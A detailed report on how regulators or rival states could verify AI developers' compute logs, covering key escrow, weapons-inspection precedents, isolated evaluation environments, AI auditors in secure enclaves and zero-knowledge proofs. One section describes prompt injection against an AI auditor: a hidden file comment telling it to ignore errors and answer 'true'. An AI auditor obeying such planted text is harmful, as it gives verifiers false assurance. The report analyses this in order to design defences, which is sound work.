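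### How the commitment proves the copy is genuine

The verifier already has the root of each hour's Merkle tree. When the holders open the log, the verifier rebuilds the trees and compares the roots. If they match, the developer deposited the same log it committed to, and no holder has changed it since.

Encrypted nonsense looks the same as an encrypted log, so an encrypted deposit is harder to check before anyone opens it. The developer could encrypt each of the 1,440 hours under its own key and split every key separately. Right after the deposit, three randomly chosen holders would combine their shares for 29 randomly chosen hours and check the decrypted logs against the roots. If a tenth of the hours were nonsense, the holders would have about a 95% chance of noticing, and the test would expose 2% of the log. Separate keys would also let a later investigation open one week without opening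 the rest.

A holder could try to block a release by handing over a false share. The developer can prevent this by publishing a hash of every share at the start. The hashes reveal nothing because the shares are long random numbers.

One form of escrow, proposed for nuclear disarmament, needs no third party. *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2018) proposed that North Korea could publish one hash covering all its nuclear and missile sites, then reveal the sites one at a time as talks progressed. The United States would get a complete declaration at the start without getting a list of targets. The first layer of each entry would give a site's type, location and status, along with a hash of the second layer, which would list the warheads and the amounts of uranium and plutonium. An AI developer could similarly put a job's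 dates and size band in the first layer and its power and traffic readings in the second.

Philippe and colleagues call this an escrow, but the declaring state keeps the data and can stop revealing it at any time. North Korea would want that option if negotiations collapsed, but an accident investigator would not want the party holding the logs to have it.

### Who could hold the log or a share of the key?

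The table compares four candidates.

| Holder | Independence | Competence | Liability for a leak | Exposure to compulsion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud provider | Weak if it owns or has invested in the developer | High, since it already keeps such records | Damages under the customer's contract | Its home government, and others where it operates |
| Accredited auditor | The developer usually pays it | Used to handling evidence, less used to chip logs | Contract, insurance, loss of accreditation | Court orders |
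| Regulator | Independent of the developer, but wants to read the log | Varies, and hackers have robbed regulators before | Penalties for staff in some countries | Its legislature and other agencies |
| International body | Independent of companies, dependent on member states | Would take years to build | Possibly none for the body itself | Staff may have legal immunity, but members can apply pressure |

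Cloud providers have the strongest practical case for holding the logs. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim and colleagues suggest that providers could give regulators high-level figures on request and keep detailed records confidential unless enforcement or legal proceedings required them. They compare this with the records that banks, airlines and telephone companies already keep for the authorities. The proposal amounts to escrow in which the holder can read the logs, though they don't work out who would decide on a release. It also fails where the developer owns the data centre.

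The other weakness is that a government could compel the escrow holder to hand over the logs. *Governing Through the Cloud* cites a 2017 Chinese law that requires companies to help with national intelligence work. It also reports that in 2022 the US government used foreign-intelligence powers to order Microsoft to give it access to at least 42,000 accounts. The paper suggests that confidential computing could protect providers by leaving them with nothing readable to hand over. Splitting the decryption key among several parties would protect a deposited log in the same way, because no single party could read it.

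If opening the log takes three of five shares, any three holders can open it or block its release. Neither the developer's side nor the government's should therefore hold more than two shares. A domestic scheme might give one share each to the cloud provider, an auditor, the regulator, a court and an independent foundation. The foundation would decide whenever the two sides disagreed, so both would have a reason to pressure it.

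This problem would be worse between rival states. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of AI training, track chips and verify how their owners use them. If each side held two of the five shares of a key to the resulting records and a neutral body held the fifth, each government would worry that the other had compromised that body. They could instead require at least one share from each side for any release, but then the inspected state could veto every release. It might as well keep the log itself under a commitment, as the designs without escrow propose.

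### The record of the weapons inspectorates

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects military sites and commercial chemical plants, so it has to protect both state and trade secrets. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* lets a state designate any information it supplies as confidential, and allows the OPCW to request only the minimum it needs. Staff sign secrecy agreements that last for five years after they leave, and a state gets at least 30 days' notice before an employee is cleared to see its files.

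The OPCW rule most relevant to compute logs is that photographs, plans and similar papers needed only to inspect one plant can stay there under lock and key. The OPCW (2019) policy on confidentiality puts detailed process data and customer lists in its highest category, and inspectors can usually read such material on site without taking it away. Inspectors may have to change their clothes or leave equipment behind so that they don't accidentally carry out information. When the OPCW holds files in the top category, a senior official other than the person making the copy must approve each copy, and the organisation logs every time an employee opens a confidential computer file.

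Any log escrow would face disputes over what inspectors can report. Under the same policy, a state can't keep information out of the preliminary findings if, after full consultation, the inspectors maintain that it is relevant to compliance. But the OPCW (2008) says it publishes nothing received from a member state without that state's consent, even if the information is unclassified.

The penalties for breaches are weaker. Under the OPCW annex, the organisation is not liable for breaches by its staff, although the director-general can discipline them and, in serious cases, waive their immunity from prosecution. A special commission hears disputes over breaches that involve both a member state and the organisation. It practises on invented cases; the 2024 case covered conciliation and arbitration, according to the OPCW's *Opening Statement to the Twenty-Sixth Annual Meeting of the Confidentiality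 Commission* (2024).

The OPCW has had breaches too. In 2018 the Netherlands expelled four Russian intelligence officers after catching them trying to break into the organisation's wireless network from a parked car. In 2019 internal documents about its investigation of an alleged chemical attack in Douma, Syria, leaked, and an inquiry the next year found that two former inspectors who disagreed with the official findings had breached their duty of confidentiality. An AI log holder should expect similar leaks if its staff come to believe it is hiding something dangerous.

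The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, claims a better record. States had feared industrial espionage from the start, and Japan pressed for especially strict secrecy rules. In a report quoted in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), the agency wrote that it had handled a very large amount of information since 1970 with no substantiated case of unauthorised disclosure and no complaint about one from an inspected state. This is the agency's assessment of itself, and complaints have come since. After an Iranian nuclear scientist was assassinated in 2012, Iran said it suspected that the killers had used information from IAEA interviews, but it produced no proof.

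The worst precedent is the UN commission that searched for banned weapons in Iraq in the 1990s. American newspapers reported in 1999 that US intelligence had used the commission's inspections to eavesdrop on the Iraqi government. A rival state would bring this up if asked to deposit its compute logs with an international body.

### The record of the financial databases

Trade repositories for derivatives are probably the closest working example of a third party that holds commercially sensitive logs. Derivatives are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate. After the 2008 financial crisis, the G20 governments agreed that companies should report derivatives to these central databases. In the EU, private companies run the repositories under the supervision of the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA). The repositories hold readable records, give named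 authorities access and publish only totals for each type of contract.

The repositories' best-known failures were in giving regulators access to data. In 2016 ESMA fined one of them, DTCC Derivatives Repository, €64,000 because regulators had waited up to 62 days to see data they were entitled to see immediately. In the United States, a release rule that looked reasonable on paper kept out many of the regulators it was meant to let in. Congress had at first required foreign regulators to promise to cover any legal costs before they could see American data. Many wouldn't or couldn't agree, and Congress dropped the condition in 2015.

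The Consolidated Audit Trail is a database of every order and trade in American shares and options. In 2012, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) ordered the stock exchanges to build it, two years after a sudden crash that took regulators months to reconstruct. The exchanges missed the original deadline and replaced their first contractor.

The longest fight was over investors' identities. Brokers and civil-liberties lawyers objected to a single database of personal data on millions of people not suspected of wrongdoing, and in 2024 a group of investors sued, calling it unconstitutional surveillance. In 2020 the SEC allowed brokers to leave out Social Security numbers, and in 2025 it stopped requiring them to report most individual investors' names, addresses and birth years. That July, a federal appeals court threw out the SEC's plan for funding the database, after brokers objected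 to paying for it.

Compute logs contain far less personal information than the audit trail, at least if the developer leaves out customers' requests and engineers' names. But the audit trail still suggests that a developer should argue about what the log contains before depositing anything, because once a complete database exists, its critics have to get fields removed one at a time.

### The case against key escrow

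Cryptographers have opposed government key escrow since 1993, when the White House proposed the Clipper chip for encrypting telephone calls. The government would have split each chip's key between two agencies, the National Institute of Standards and Technology and a part of the Treasury. Both answered to the president, so the split offered little protection against the government. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that users could disable the escrow feature while keeping the encryption.

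*Keys Under Doormats* (2015), by Harold Abelson, Ross Anderson and thirteen other security experts, made the general case against escrow after American and British officials asked for access to encrypted messages. It argued that such access would reverse the good practice of deleting keys right after use, which prevents a later theft from exposing earlier messages. The added complexity would create security flaws, and the stores of escrowed keys would be concentrated targets, since whoever stole the keys could read everything they protected. The paper also pointed out that nobody had explained which governments would get access.

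The first two objections are weaker for compute logs. Officials in 2015 wanted immediate access to the communications of billions of people. A log escrow would cover perhaps a few dozen companies, would rarely be opened, and would not require anyone to weaken encryption elsewhere. It would still require developers to keep hourly readings that their chips could otherwise erase.

The last two apply in full. If the same five holders served every developer in a country, they would be an obvious target, and a thief who got three shares for one developer might well get them for all. Using different holders for different developers would limit the damage. The question of which governments get access has no technical answer.

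Similar proposals for other AI assets have met the same difficulties. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) discusses chips that would encrypt a model's weights during training, so that nobody could release the model without a key that several parties might have to authorise together. It accepts that this would not stop the developer from misusing the model internally. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers whether the United States could place resources such as AI chips in escrow to back a promise to limit its AI development. It finds it unclear when the country should get them back, and warns that a country with powerful AI might steal them. A developer loses nothing by depositing a copy of a log. But a mistaken release is harder to reverse than a mistaken seizure of chips, because a log can't become secret again once somebody has read it.

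### When should the log open?

A court order is the most familiar condition for release. Judges can weigh the developer's objections, but a court in one country may have no power over a holder in another, and appeals can take years. A competitor could also abuse this condition by suing the developer and demanding the logs as evidence. An intelligence court might order the holders to release the logs and forbid them to tell the developer. No contract can override such an order, so the developer's main protection is to choose holders that no single government can compel.

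A failed challenge sounds like a more objective condition for release, but even an honest log can produce a few mismatches, and the verifier might count each one as a failure. The condition should apply only when the developer can't produce any record that matches its own hash. A developer with something to hide could still block release by claiming that a fire or a disk failure destroyed the records, which is a good reason to have a deposit.

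A serious incident is the release condition that best justifies escrow, but it is also the hardest to define. A government might use a minor fault as an excuse to look at a company's research, and a developer might keep quiet about an incident to avoid having its logs opened, so someone other than the regulator or the developer should decide whether an incident qualifies.

Releasing logs after a fixed time would need no decision from anybody. If every log were opened after three years, a developer that cheated would know that the truth would come out, but three years is a long time in AI and the advantage might be worth the penalty. The old logs would also help competitors if the developer's methods hadn't changed. It seems better to destroy the logs after a fixed time, provided that nobody can delay an investigation until they are gone.

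A clause that combines these conditions might read:

> The developer shall deposit each month's log, encrypted under new keys, within seven days of the month's end, and shall divide each key among five holders so that any three can decrypt the log. Holders shall use their shares only for a request entered in a register that the developer can read, and only if (a) a court has ordered the release after hearing the developer; (b) the developer has failed for 14 days to produce a record matching its commitment; or (c) an independent panel has found that the log is likely to explain an incident that caused death, serious injury or major damage. The release shall cover only the hours and types of reading named in the request, and investigators shall examine them in a supervised room and take away only their findings. The developer may file an objection with the panel within ten days, and the panel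 shall decide within ten more. The release shall go ahead unless the panel or a court forbids it. Holders shall destroy the log and their shares after three years, unless a request is pending.

The fourth paragraph is based on the OPCW principle that the inspected party can argue but can't veto. Police and intelligence agencies would resist the register because it would rule out secret investigations. The third paragraph is the hardest to enforce, because investigators who read a month of readings will remember some of what they saw.

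## Can an inspector check a log without reading it?

Engineers can write software that deletes everything except its answer, whereas a human investigator can't choose to forget. An evaluation environment is an isolated facility built around such software. The developer puts in a secret record, a program that both sides have approved examines it, and only an answer in an agreed form comes out. Harack (2026) points out in *AI Verification* that both sides can inspect every byte of the program, while nobody can examine a human inspector that thoroughly.

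In the running example, the developer would feed in its 72 million hourly readings. The program would check them against the roots the developer sent during the run, add them up and print "above 10^26 FLOP". An ordinary computer could do this quickly, but it is much harder to convince both sides that the computer is running the right program and reveals nothing else.

### The nuclear precedent

Arms-control researchers faced the same problem with warheads. An inspector can confirm that a closed container holds a warhead by measuring the radiation coming through its walls, but an expert could learn a lot about the warhead's materials and design from the full measurement. An information barrier analyses the measurement internally and shows the inspector only a pass or a fail.

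Cankaya describes two American examples. CIVET ran jointly developed software on hardware simple enough for both sides to inspect completely. TRIS used custom hardware that only compared a compressed version of the radiation spectrum with a reference.

The host country worries that the device will store or transmit the full measurement, while the inspecting country worries that it will show a pass regardless of what is in the container. The inspectors could take the device apart afterwards to look for tricks, but the host would refuse because the device might still contain the secret data.

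Examining the electronics beforehand can't rule out sabotage, because some changes are too small to find. Cankaya cites researchers who sabotaged a chip by changing only the impurities in its silicon. They didn't add components or alter the layout, so even an electron microscope would probably miss the change. A review he quotes found "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities in an electronic system." A Princeton group built an information barrier with the processor from the Apple II, reasoning that nobody in the 1970s would have planted a backdoor in it for a future warhead inspection. No treaty has yet relied on an information barrier to confirm a warhead.

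### Each side brings its own computer

After three decades of such attempts, Cankaya thinks rival states should stop trying to build a computer that both can trust. In his 2026 draft, each side trusts only its own computer, and both control what goes in and out. The environment would be inside the developer's data centre but cut off from its networks. It would contain at least three computers, one trusted by the developer's side, one by the verifier's and one by a third party. They would come from different suppliers and share as little code as possible. A check would go like this:

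1. The verifier sends in the hashes it wants to challenge over a one-way link. The sending end has a laser but no receiver, and the receiving end has no laser, so nothing can travel back.
2. The developer supplies the matching records. Splitters, which are little more than glass fibres fused together, give each computer an identical copy.
3. Each computer checks the records against the hashes, repeats the recorded computation and decides whether the work followed the rules.
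4. The computers compare their answers, and nothing leaves unless they match.
5. The answer leaves through a relay that the developer controls. The relay converts the light signal to an electrical one and back again, and can send it at a random moment, so the verifier's computer can't hide a message in the light or its timing. The verifier gets a copy of the outgoing signal to check that the relay didn't change the answer.

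The two sides need to jointly inspect only the optical parts, which contain no electronics where anything could be hidden. Either side could take out a splitter and look at it under a microscope.

Any machine fast enough to repeat AI computations is too complicated for either side to be sure it is trustworthy. Cankaya proposes that each side use a small, simple computer to supervise a fast one it doesn't trust. The small computer gives the fast one the inputs but withholds the result the developer recorded, so a compromised fast machine can't copy the expected answer.

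The limit on deliberate faults matters because the verifier's computer has access to the developer's secrets. The computer's makers could program it to give a wrong answer only if, for example, the model has more than a trillion parameters. The mismatch would block the release, but the verifier would still learn one bit, in this case that the model is above that size.

A single fault could reveal more than one bit if the computer keeps data between checks and is programmed to use that data to time the fault. In a series of 3,000 checks, the position of one failure can convey about 11.5 bits. The two sides could limit this leak by wiping the computers between checks or releasing one verdict for the whole series.

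The developer could also rig its own computer to disagree with the other two whenever the verdict would go against the developer. This would hide the verdict, but investigators would still see the disagreement and could start with the computer whose answer differed.

### A neutral building instead

In *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), Harack, Trager and colleagues propose that countries install narrow-purpose verification hardware in their data centres and build one "mutually verified data center" to run the checks. They think rules about AI work in data centres could become verifiable within a few years if governments made a serious effort.

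Harack's 2026 article describes how such a building might work. The prover's hardware produces commitments while it does its normal work. The prover later takes the data to a neutral site that both sides oversee. The commitments show that the data is the original, and the tests run there.

One shared building is easier to guard than an environment in every data centre, but the records have to leave the developer's premises. Cankaya's draft would not let confidential data leave them even in encrypted form, though he accepts that each extra site is another place where information could leak. A developer might agree to send a few gigabytes of chip readings to a neutral site, but it would be much more reluctant to send a trillion-parameter model so that inspectors could repeat part of its training.

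Both sides also have to trust the neutral site's electronics, as in the nuclear case. They could solve this by putting Cankaya's separate computers inside the site.

### Tests with stand-ins and real secrets

The tests so far have relied on TEEs, so their results apply more to dealings between companies and friendly regulators than to dealings between hostile states. In 2024 OpenMined, a non-profit that writes software for computing on private data, ran a pilot with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (then the AI Safety Institute). The aim was to let the institute test a model without seeing its weights or showing Anthropic the test questions.

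*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a procedure in which each side published a fake version of its secret and a researcher used the fakes to write the test code. Both sides read and approved the code, then sent their actual files through encrypted connections to an NVIDIA H100 running in a trusted execution environment (TEE) on Microsoft's cloud. The researcher received the result, and the TEE shut down.

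GPT-2, an old public model, stood in for Anthropic's model, and five rows of a biology dataset stood in for the institute's questions, so the files weren't really secret. The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on a call. Moving files and computing took 1 minute and 11 seconds, and the rest was spent agreeing on what to run. Participants wanted a simpler sign that the result was sound, like the padlock in a web browser. The institute's side could see the model's architecture, which a developer would want to hide in a real test.

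*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a test with real secrets, which Google announced in August 2026. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with unpublished prompts from a safety benchmark run by MLCommons, an industry consortium. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own private prompts about harmful content. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither evaluator could see the model's weights, and Google DeepMind couldn't see the prompts or the model's responses.

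Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) say in *Double Blind Evals* that the protection holds if the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer don't collude. In this test, Google owned both the model and the cloud, so the evaluators relied on the chip manufacturers to protect their prompts from Google. A regulator checking a compute log could ask for a cloud that the developer doesn't own.

Harack thinks the method from the 2024 pilot could be used at scale today for commercial models, though he would not rely on it against a determined effort by the United States or China. The pilot's researchers were more cautious, warning that when many GPUs work together, the timing of their communication could leak information about the model. This risk matters less for compute reports, because one machine can add up the readings from all 50,000 chips.

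In *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations*, the US standards agency NIST announces a joint research project on testing AI systems when the models, data or benchmarks must stay confidential.

### An AI that reads the files

Ordinary software can add up readings, but some rules require judgement, such as whether a developer's code does what its report claims. *Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) tested whether a language model could make such judgements inside a TEE. This model, the auditor, can list, search and read the owner's files, but it may answer the verifier's questions only with "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". A second language model, on the verifier's side, breaks a broad question into narrow ones and interprets the answers.

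Rowstron tested the system on 21 computer-science papers with public code, treating the code as private. The system answered two questions about each paper. The first was whether the code implemented the paper, and the answer was yes for 18 papers, partially for two and no for one. The second was whether there was good evidence that the code had produced the paper's results, and the answer was yes for 19 and no for two. Rowstron checked the five unexpected answers and thought they were right. He then paired each codebase with a randomly chosen wrong paper, and the system answered no to both questions in all 21 cases.

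It was less consistent on three questions that didn't depend on the paper, about whether the code was complete, how polished it was and whether its cryptography was correct. The code was the same in both rounds, yet 18 of the 63 answers changed, including eight of the 21 about cryptography. (Rowstron puts the share of changed answers at under 20%, which seems to count all 105 answers.)

As another check, Rowstron gave a coding assistant full access to the code, and its results conflicted with 11 of the 105 first-round answers. The assistant used the same Gemini model as the auditor, so both could have made the same mistakes.

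The auditor was good at spotting omissions. When Rowstron ran it on a draft of his own paper, it found that the paper described a question limit he hadn't yet programmed.

The experiment tested the AI's judgement but not whether the system could keep the files secret. Rowstron's computer had no suitable TEE, so he simulated one, and the auditor sent the files it read to Google's model over the internet. A smaller model could run entirely inside the TEE, but Rowstron expects it to perform worse.

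Cankaya describes a demonstration closer to compute reporting. Hausenloy and Li gave readings of a job's power, utilisation, memory, clock speed and temperature to a version of Claude, which judged whether the job was training or inference and how large a model it involved.

### Who writes the software?

If the developer writes the examining program, it can make the program always approve, while a program written by the verifier might leak secrets. For a compute total, they can write it together, because a program that checks hashes and adds up numbers is short enough for both sides to read in full. The software in the Google test had public source code, so a single honest person could expose a swapped program by rebuilding the software and getting a different hash from the attested one.

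Harack argues that verifiers sometimes need to keep their tests secret. A test of whether a model can help make biological weapons may contain dangerous knowledge, and a developer who knows the questions can train its model to pass the test.

Neither reason applies to a compute total, because a developer that has already committed to its readings isn't helped by knowing that the program will add them up. The second reason applies to classifiers that tell training from other work. For example, Rahman and Tajdari's classifier was less accurate on workloads disguised using inside knowledge of how it worked.

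In the Google test, Trask and colleagues let each side black out the secret parts of its program. The hidden parts could use only functions from an approved list, none of which could send data out of the environment. The agreed result still has to leave, though, and an evaluator's hidden code could encode part of a secret in a test score. A score between 0 and 1 with ten decimal places can carry about 33 bits of information. Rounding it to the nearest whole per cent cuts that to less than 7 bits.

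### How much do yes/no answers reveal?

Rowstron gives a simple upper limit:

leakage in bits ≤ number of questions × log₂(number of possible answers)

With four possible answers to each of 40 questions, a session can reveal at most 40 × 2 = 80 bits. This limit protects large secrets well. The example model's weights take up 2 TB, or 1.6 × 10^13 bits, so a verifier would need at least 200 billion sessions to extract them all.

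The limit gives much less protection to the small secrets in a compute log. Suppose the verifier knows only that a run used between 10^25 and 10^27 FLOP. It could ask whether the total is above 10^26, then keep halving the remaining range (on a logarithmic scale) with each question. Nine questions would pin the total down to within 1%. With 40 questions, it could do the same for the chip count, the model's size and the batch size.

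Who chooses the questions therefore matters more to a developer than the number of bits. A rule could allow only one question, fixed in advance, such as whether any run passed 10^26 FLOP. Rowstron suggests a more flexible version in which the owner of the files must approve each question before the auditor answers it.

Limiting the number of questions can also prevent a useful audit. In the tests with the right papers, the system asked between 23 and 54 questions per codebase, and seven of the 21 audits needed more than 40. The time the auditor takes to reply could reveal information too. Rowstron suggests making every answer take the same time, such as 20 minutes, but 40 questions would then take more than 13 hours.

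The Government Digital Service's *using privacy enhancing technologies to enable international data sharing* (2025) describes a different way to limit answers. In a British pilot, a TEE summed figures from two sites, added random noise to each total with ε = 1, and hid any result below five. This method suits statistics about many people better than compute totals, for the reasons given earlier. Noise also offers little protection if the verifier can repeat a question, because averaging 100 answers with fresh noise cuts the typical error to a tenth.

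Cankaya tolerates much less leakage than Rowstron does, because he is considering rival states and the verifier's computer would handle weights, training data and customers' data. He thinks even a few bits could matter. One bit might be enough to confirm to a rival government that a particular secret project exists.

### Can a developer fool an AI inspector?

A developer could hide instructions in its files (prompt injection), such as a comment telling the auditor to ignore errors and answer "true". Rowstron accepts that the auditor can't avoid reading such text, because it has to read the files to judge them.

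His system is meant to leave evidence of attempted prompt injection. Before the audit starts, the owner commits to a hash of every file, so the owner can't plant new text in response to the questions. The auditor and the owner then sign a running record of everything the auditor reads. The verifier can also ask whether the files show any sign of prompt injection.

The weakness is that only the owner can decrypt the detailed record. A verifier who receives "true" has no particular reason to demand the record, and if the owner is a rival state, no court can force it to hand over the key. The 21 codebases were also ordinary research projects, so the experiment didn't measure how often a deliberate attack would succeed.

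Compute logs leave less room for this trick than code does because they are mostly numbers, and the developer could remove job names and comments, which it would want to keep private anyway. Customers' requests and the model's answers are much riskier, but an inspector would have to read them to tell a fraud operation from a customer-service desk.

An AI inspector would also be awkward to use in Cankaya's design, which releases nothing unless all the computers agree. If separate AI inspectors gave inconsistent answers as often as Rowstron's auditor did on the three less consistent questions, more than a quarter of checks could end in an investigation. The two sides could avoid this by running exactly the same model in a repeatable way on every computer, but then a single well-written prompt injection would deceive every copy.

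### What would the physical security cost?

In his draft design, Cankaya aims to keep the cost of the whole verification system below 10% of the cost of the hardware it monitors, and ideally below 1%. If the 50,000 chips in the example cost $30,000 each, the total would be $1.5 billion, and 1% of that would be $15 million. The evaluation environment might need only three racks of equipment.

The larger continuing cost would probably be staff. Filling one guard post day and night takes about five full-time staff, so two posts for each side would take about 20. At $100,000 a year each, that is $2 million a year for one site. This would be a small expense for the example developer, but a country with 50 monitored data centres would pay $100 million a year. A neutral building would cost far less to guard, but the records would have to be moved there securely.

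Unsolved practical problems may be a bigger obstacle than money. Cankaya leaves open how the two sides would install their computers without giving each other a chance to tamper with them, who would build the device that feeds in the verifier's questions, and how to power the environment, since a computer can leak information through its power cable.

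## How could a developer prove it stayed under a threshold and reveal nothing else?

A developer can use a cryptographic method called a zero-knowledge proof to convince anyone that a statement is true, such as "this total is below 10^26 FLOP", without revealing anything else about the data behind it. The developer computes the proof on its own machines and sends the verifier a short file to check. Unlike an evaluation environment, this method doesn't need guards, one-way links or computers from several suppliers to protect the log.

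How useful the proof is depends on which of two statements it proves, and people often confuse them. With tools that cryptocurrencies already use, a developer could prove that a set of sealed meter readings adds up to no more than the limit. But nobody has proved that a particular large model came from a training computation no bigger than the limit.

### Three properties

Each proof involves a public statement and some secret data that makes it true, which cryptographers call the witness. Here the witness might be the chips' readings. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, require these properties, among others:

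- **Completeness:** if the statement is true and the developer follows the procedure, the verifier accepts the proof.
- **Soundness:** if the statement is false, a cheating developer has only a negligible chance of persuading the verifier.
- **Zero knowledge:** the verifier learns nothing about the witness except that the statement is true.

Completeness here means something different from completeness in reporting. A proof can be complete in this sense even if the developer left half its chips out of the report.

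Cryptographers test whether a proof is zero-knowledge by asking whether someone without the secret could fake a convincing exchange of messages if they knew the verifier's random challenges in advance. If they could, the messages reveal nothing about the secret. A real developer doesn't know the challenges in advance, so it can't cheat this way.

People in the cryptocurrency industry often say "ZK" (zero-knowledge) when they mean only that a proof is short, as Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) point out in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*. A developer should check that a product sold as "ZK" actually hides its data.

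### Adding up sealed readings

Suppose three meters record 3, 4 and 2 units of compute, and the limit is 10. The developer wants to prove that it stayed within the limit without revealing the readings or their total.

Salted hashes don't help, because nobody can add up numbers hidden inside them. A Pedersen commitment does allow this. It has the form

C = g^x × h^r

where x is the reading, r is a random number, and g and h are fixed public numbers. After multiplying, the developer divides by a public prime number and keeps only the remainder. With g = 2, h = 3 and the prime 23, which is far too small for real use, the commitments are:

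| | Reading (x) | Random number (r) | Commitment (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meter 1 | 3 | 5 | 12 |
| Meter 2 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Meter 3 | 2 | 6 | 18 |
| Combined | 9 | 13 | 8 |

The verifier sees only the commitments 12, 6 and 18. It multiplies them to get 1,296, which leaves a remainder of 8 when divided by 23. Multiplying the commitments adds the exponents, so 8 is a commitment to the total, though the verifier doesn't know that the total is 9. The verifier can also turn 8 into 13, a commitment to the unused allowance, which is 10 minus the total.

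The commitments hide the readings perfectly, because any reading can produce any commitment if paired with the right random number. For example, a commitment of 12 could come from a reading of 3 and the random number 5, or from a reading of 2 and the random number 1. A developer who found a second pair could later claim a different reading, but with the much larger numbers in real systems, nobody knows a practical way to find one.

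The developer still has to prove that the unused allowance isn't negative. This isn't straightforward because exponents wrap around like the hours on a clock. In the toy example they repeat every 11, so an allowance of −1 looks the same as one of 10, and a developer that had used 11 units would seem to have used none.

A range proof solves this by showing that a committed number lies between zero and a maximum far below the point where the numbers repeat. The developer can write the number in binary, commit to the digits, and prove that each is 0 or 1 and that together they make up the committed number. *Bulletproofs* (Bünz, Bootle and colleagues, 2018) shows how to make such proofs short. A total of about 10^26 FLOP needs 87 binary digits, and a proof for a number of up to 128 binary digits would be about 740 bytes.

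Each reading also needs a range proof, or the developer could invent a fourth meter with a reading of −5. The same problem arises when cryptocurrency exchanges prove they can repay customers without revealing anyone's balance. Bünz and colleagues describe a scheme in which range proofs stop an exchange from adding fake accounts with negative balances. Some cryptocurrencies, including Monero, use similar proofs to hide the amounts people pay each other.

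In the example run, each of the 50,000 chips could commit to its own total. The commitments would take up about 1.6 MB, and the verifier could multiply them together itself. The developer couldn't prove that it stayed below 10^26 FLOP, because it used 1.04 × 10^26. But it could prove that its total was between 10^26 and 10^27, and the verifier would learn that range without trusting the developer's arithmetic.

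If the developer commits to false meter readings, it can produce a valid proof of a false total. To prevent this, each chip would have to make and sign its own commitment, using a kind of protected counter that NVIDIA's chips don't yet offer. The total would also leave out any chip that sends no commitment, and the number of commitments would reveal the number of chips.

### What a proof of training has to show

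A verifier can't tell from a sum of meter readings which model the chips were training. A developer might have used only 9 × 10^25 FLOP this year, but to improve a model that had already taken 5 × 10^25 last year. If the threshold applies to each model, the verifier needs to connect the compute to the model.

*Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas et al., 2024) defines a proof of training, which shows that a party correctly trained a committed model on a committed dataset and reveals nothing more about either. The training procedure determines how many operations the run takes, so the developer could extend the proof to show that this number is below a threshold. The proof would cover only that model, so a developer would need a separate proof for each model it trained.

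To make training provable, cryptographers turn each step into equations. Take a model with a single parameter, w = 3, which predicts an answer by multiplying its input by w. The training example has an input of 2 and a correct answer of 10. One step goes as follows:

1. The forward pass makes the prediction: 3 × 2 = 6.
2. The backward pass works out how changing w would affect the error: (6 − 10) × 2 = −8.
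3. The optimiser adjusts w, here with a learning rate of 0.125: 3 − 0.125 × (−8) = 4.

The developer commits to the data and to the weights before and after the step. It then proves that the hidden numbers satisfy all three equations. A large model needs far more equations, but most of them also consist of additions and multiplications. For functions that don't, such as tanh, *SUMMER* (Li and Fan, 2025) uses lookup proofs, which show that each input-output pair appears in a known table.

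Proving a million steps separately would leave the verifier with a million proofs. Recursion avoids this by making each proof after the first also show that the previous proof was valid, so the verifier checks only the last one. With the method from Abbaszadeh and colleagues, this last proof is the same size however many steps there were, and the developer doesn't need to fix the number in advance. *zkDL* (2023), an earlier system, instead handles the layers and steps in parallel, according to *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025).

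Researchers have so far tested zero-knowledge proofs of training on small models. *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training* (Garg, Goel and colleagues, 2023) used logistic regression, a simple statistical method. Abbaszadeh and colleagues used an image-recognition network with 10 million parameters, and Li and Fan used a recurrent network, an older type of language model, with 12 million. The example model is more than 80,000 times as large as either network.

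Liang and colleagues handle models with up to 13 billion parameters by leaving training out of the proof. The developer commits to a finished model, an auditor then chooses some text, and the developer proves how well the model predicts it. This is useful for checking claims about what a model can do, but it can't show that a developer stayed below a compute threshold, because two developers could get the same result after using very different amounts of compute.

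### Checking a matrix product without redoing it

Most of the arithmetic in training is multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. Multiplying two matrices that each have 16,384 rows and 16,384 columns takes about 4.4 trillion multiplications. A sumcheck lets the verifier confirm the answer without repeating those multiplications.

Each entry in the answer is a sum of products. Suppose the row is (1, 2) and the column is (3, 4), so the correct entry is 1 × 3 + 2 × 4 = 11. The check works like this:

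1. The developer replaces the row with the formula a(t) = 1 + t, which gives 1 when t is 0 and 2 when t is 1. It replaces the column with b(t) = 3 + t.
2. It multiplies the two formulas and sends the verifier the result, p(t) = t² + 4t + 3.
3. The verifier checks that p(0) + p(1) = 3 + 8 = 11.
4. The verifier picks a random value of t, say 5, and calculates p(5) = 48.
5. The developer uses its commitments to the row and column to prove that a(5) = 6 and b(5) = 8. The verifier checks that 6 × 8 = 48.

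If the developer had claimed that the entry was 12, it would have needed a different formula to pass step 3, such as t² + 5t + 3, which gives 53 instead of 48 at t = 5. Two different formulas of this type agree for at most two values of t, so a verifier choosing from billions of values will almost certainly catch the lie.

For longer rows, each round of the check halves the number of terms, so a row of 16,384 numbers takes 14 rounds. The verifier can also cover the whole table with a single check by testing a random combination of all the rows and columns. In the zero-knowledge version, the developer disguises the numbers it sends in each round.

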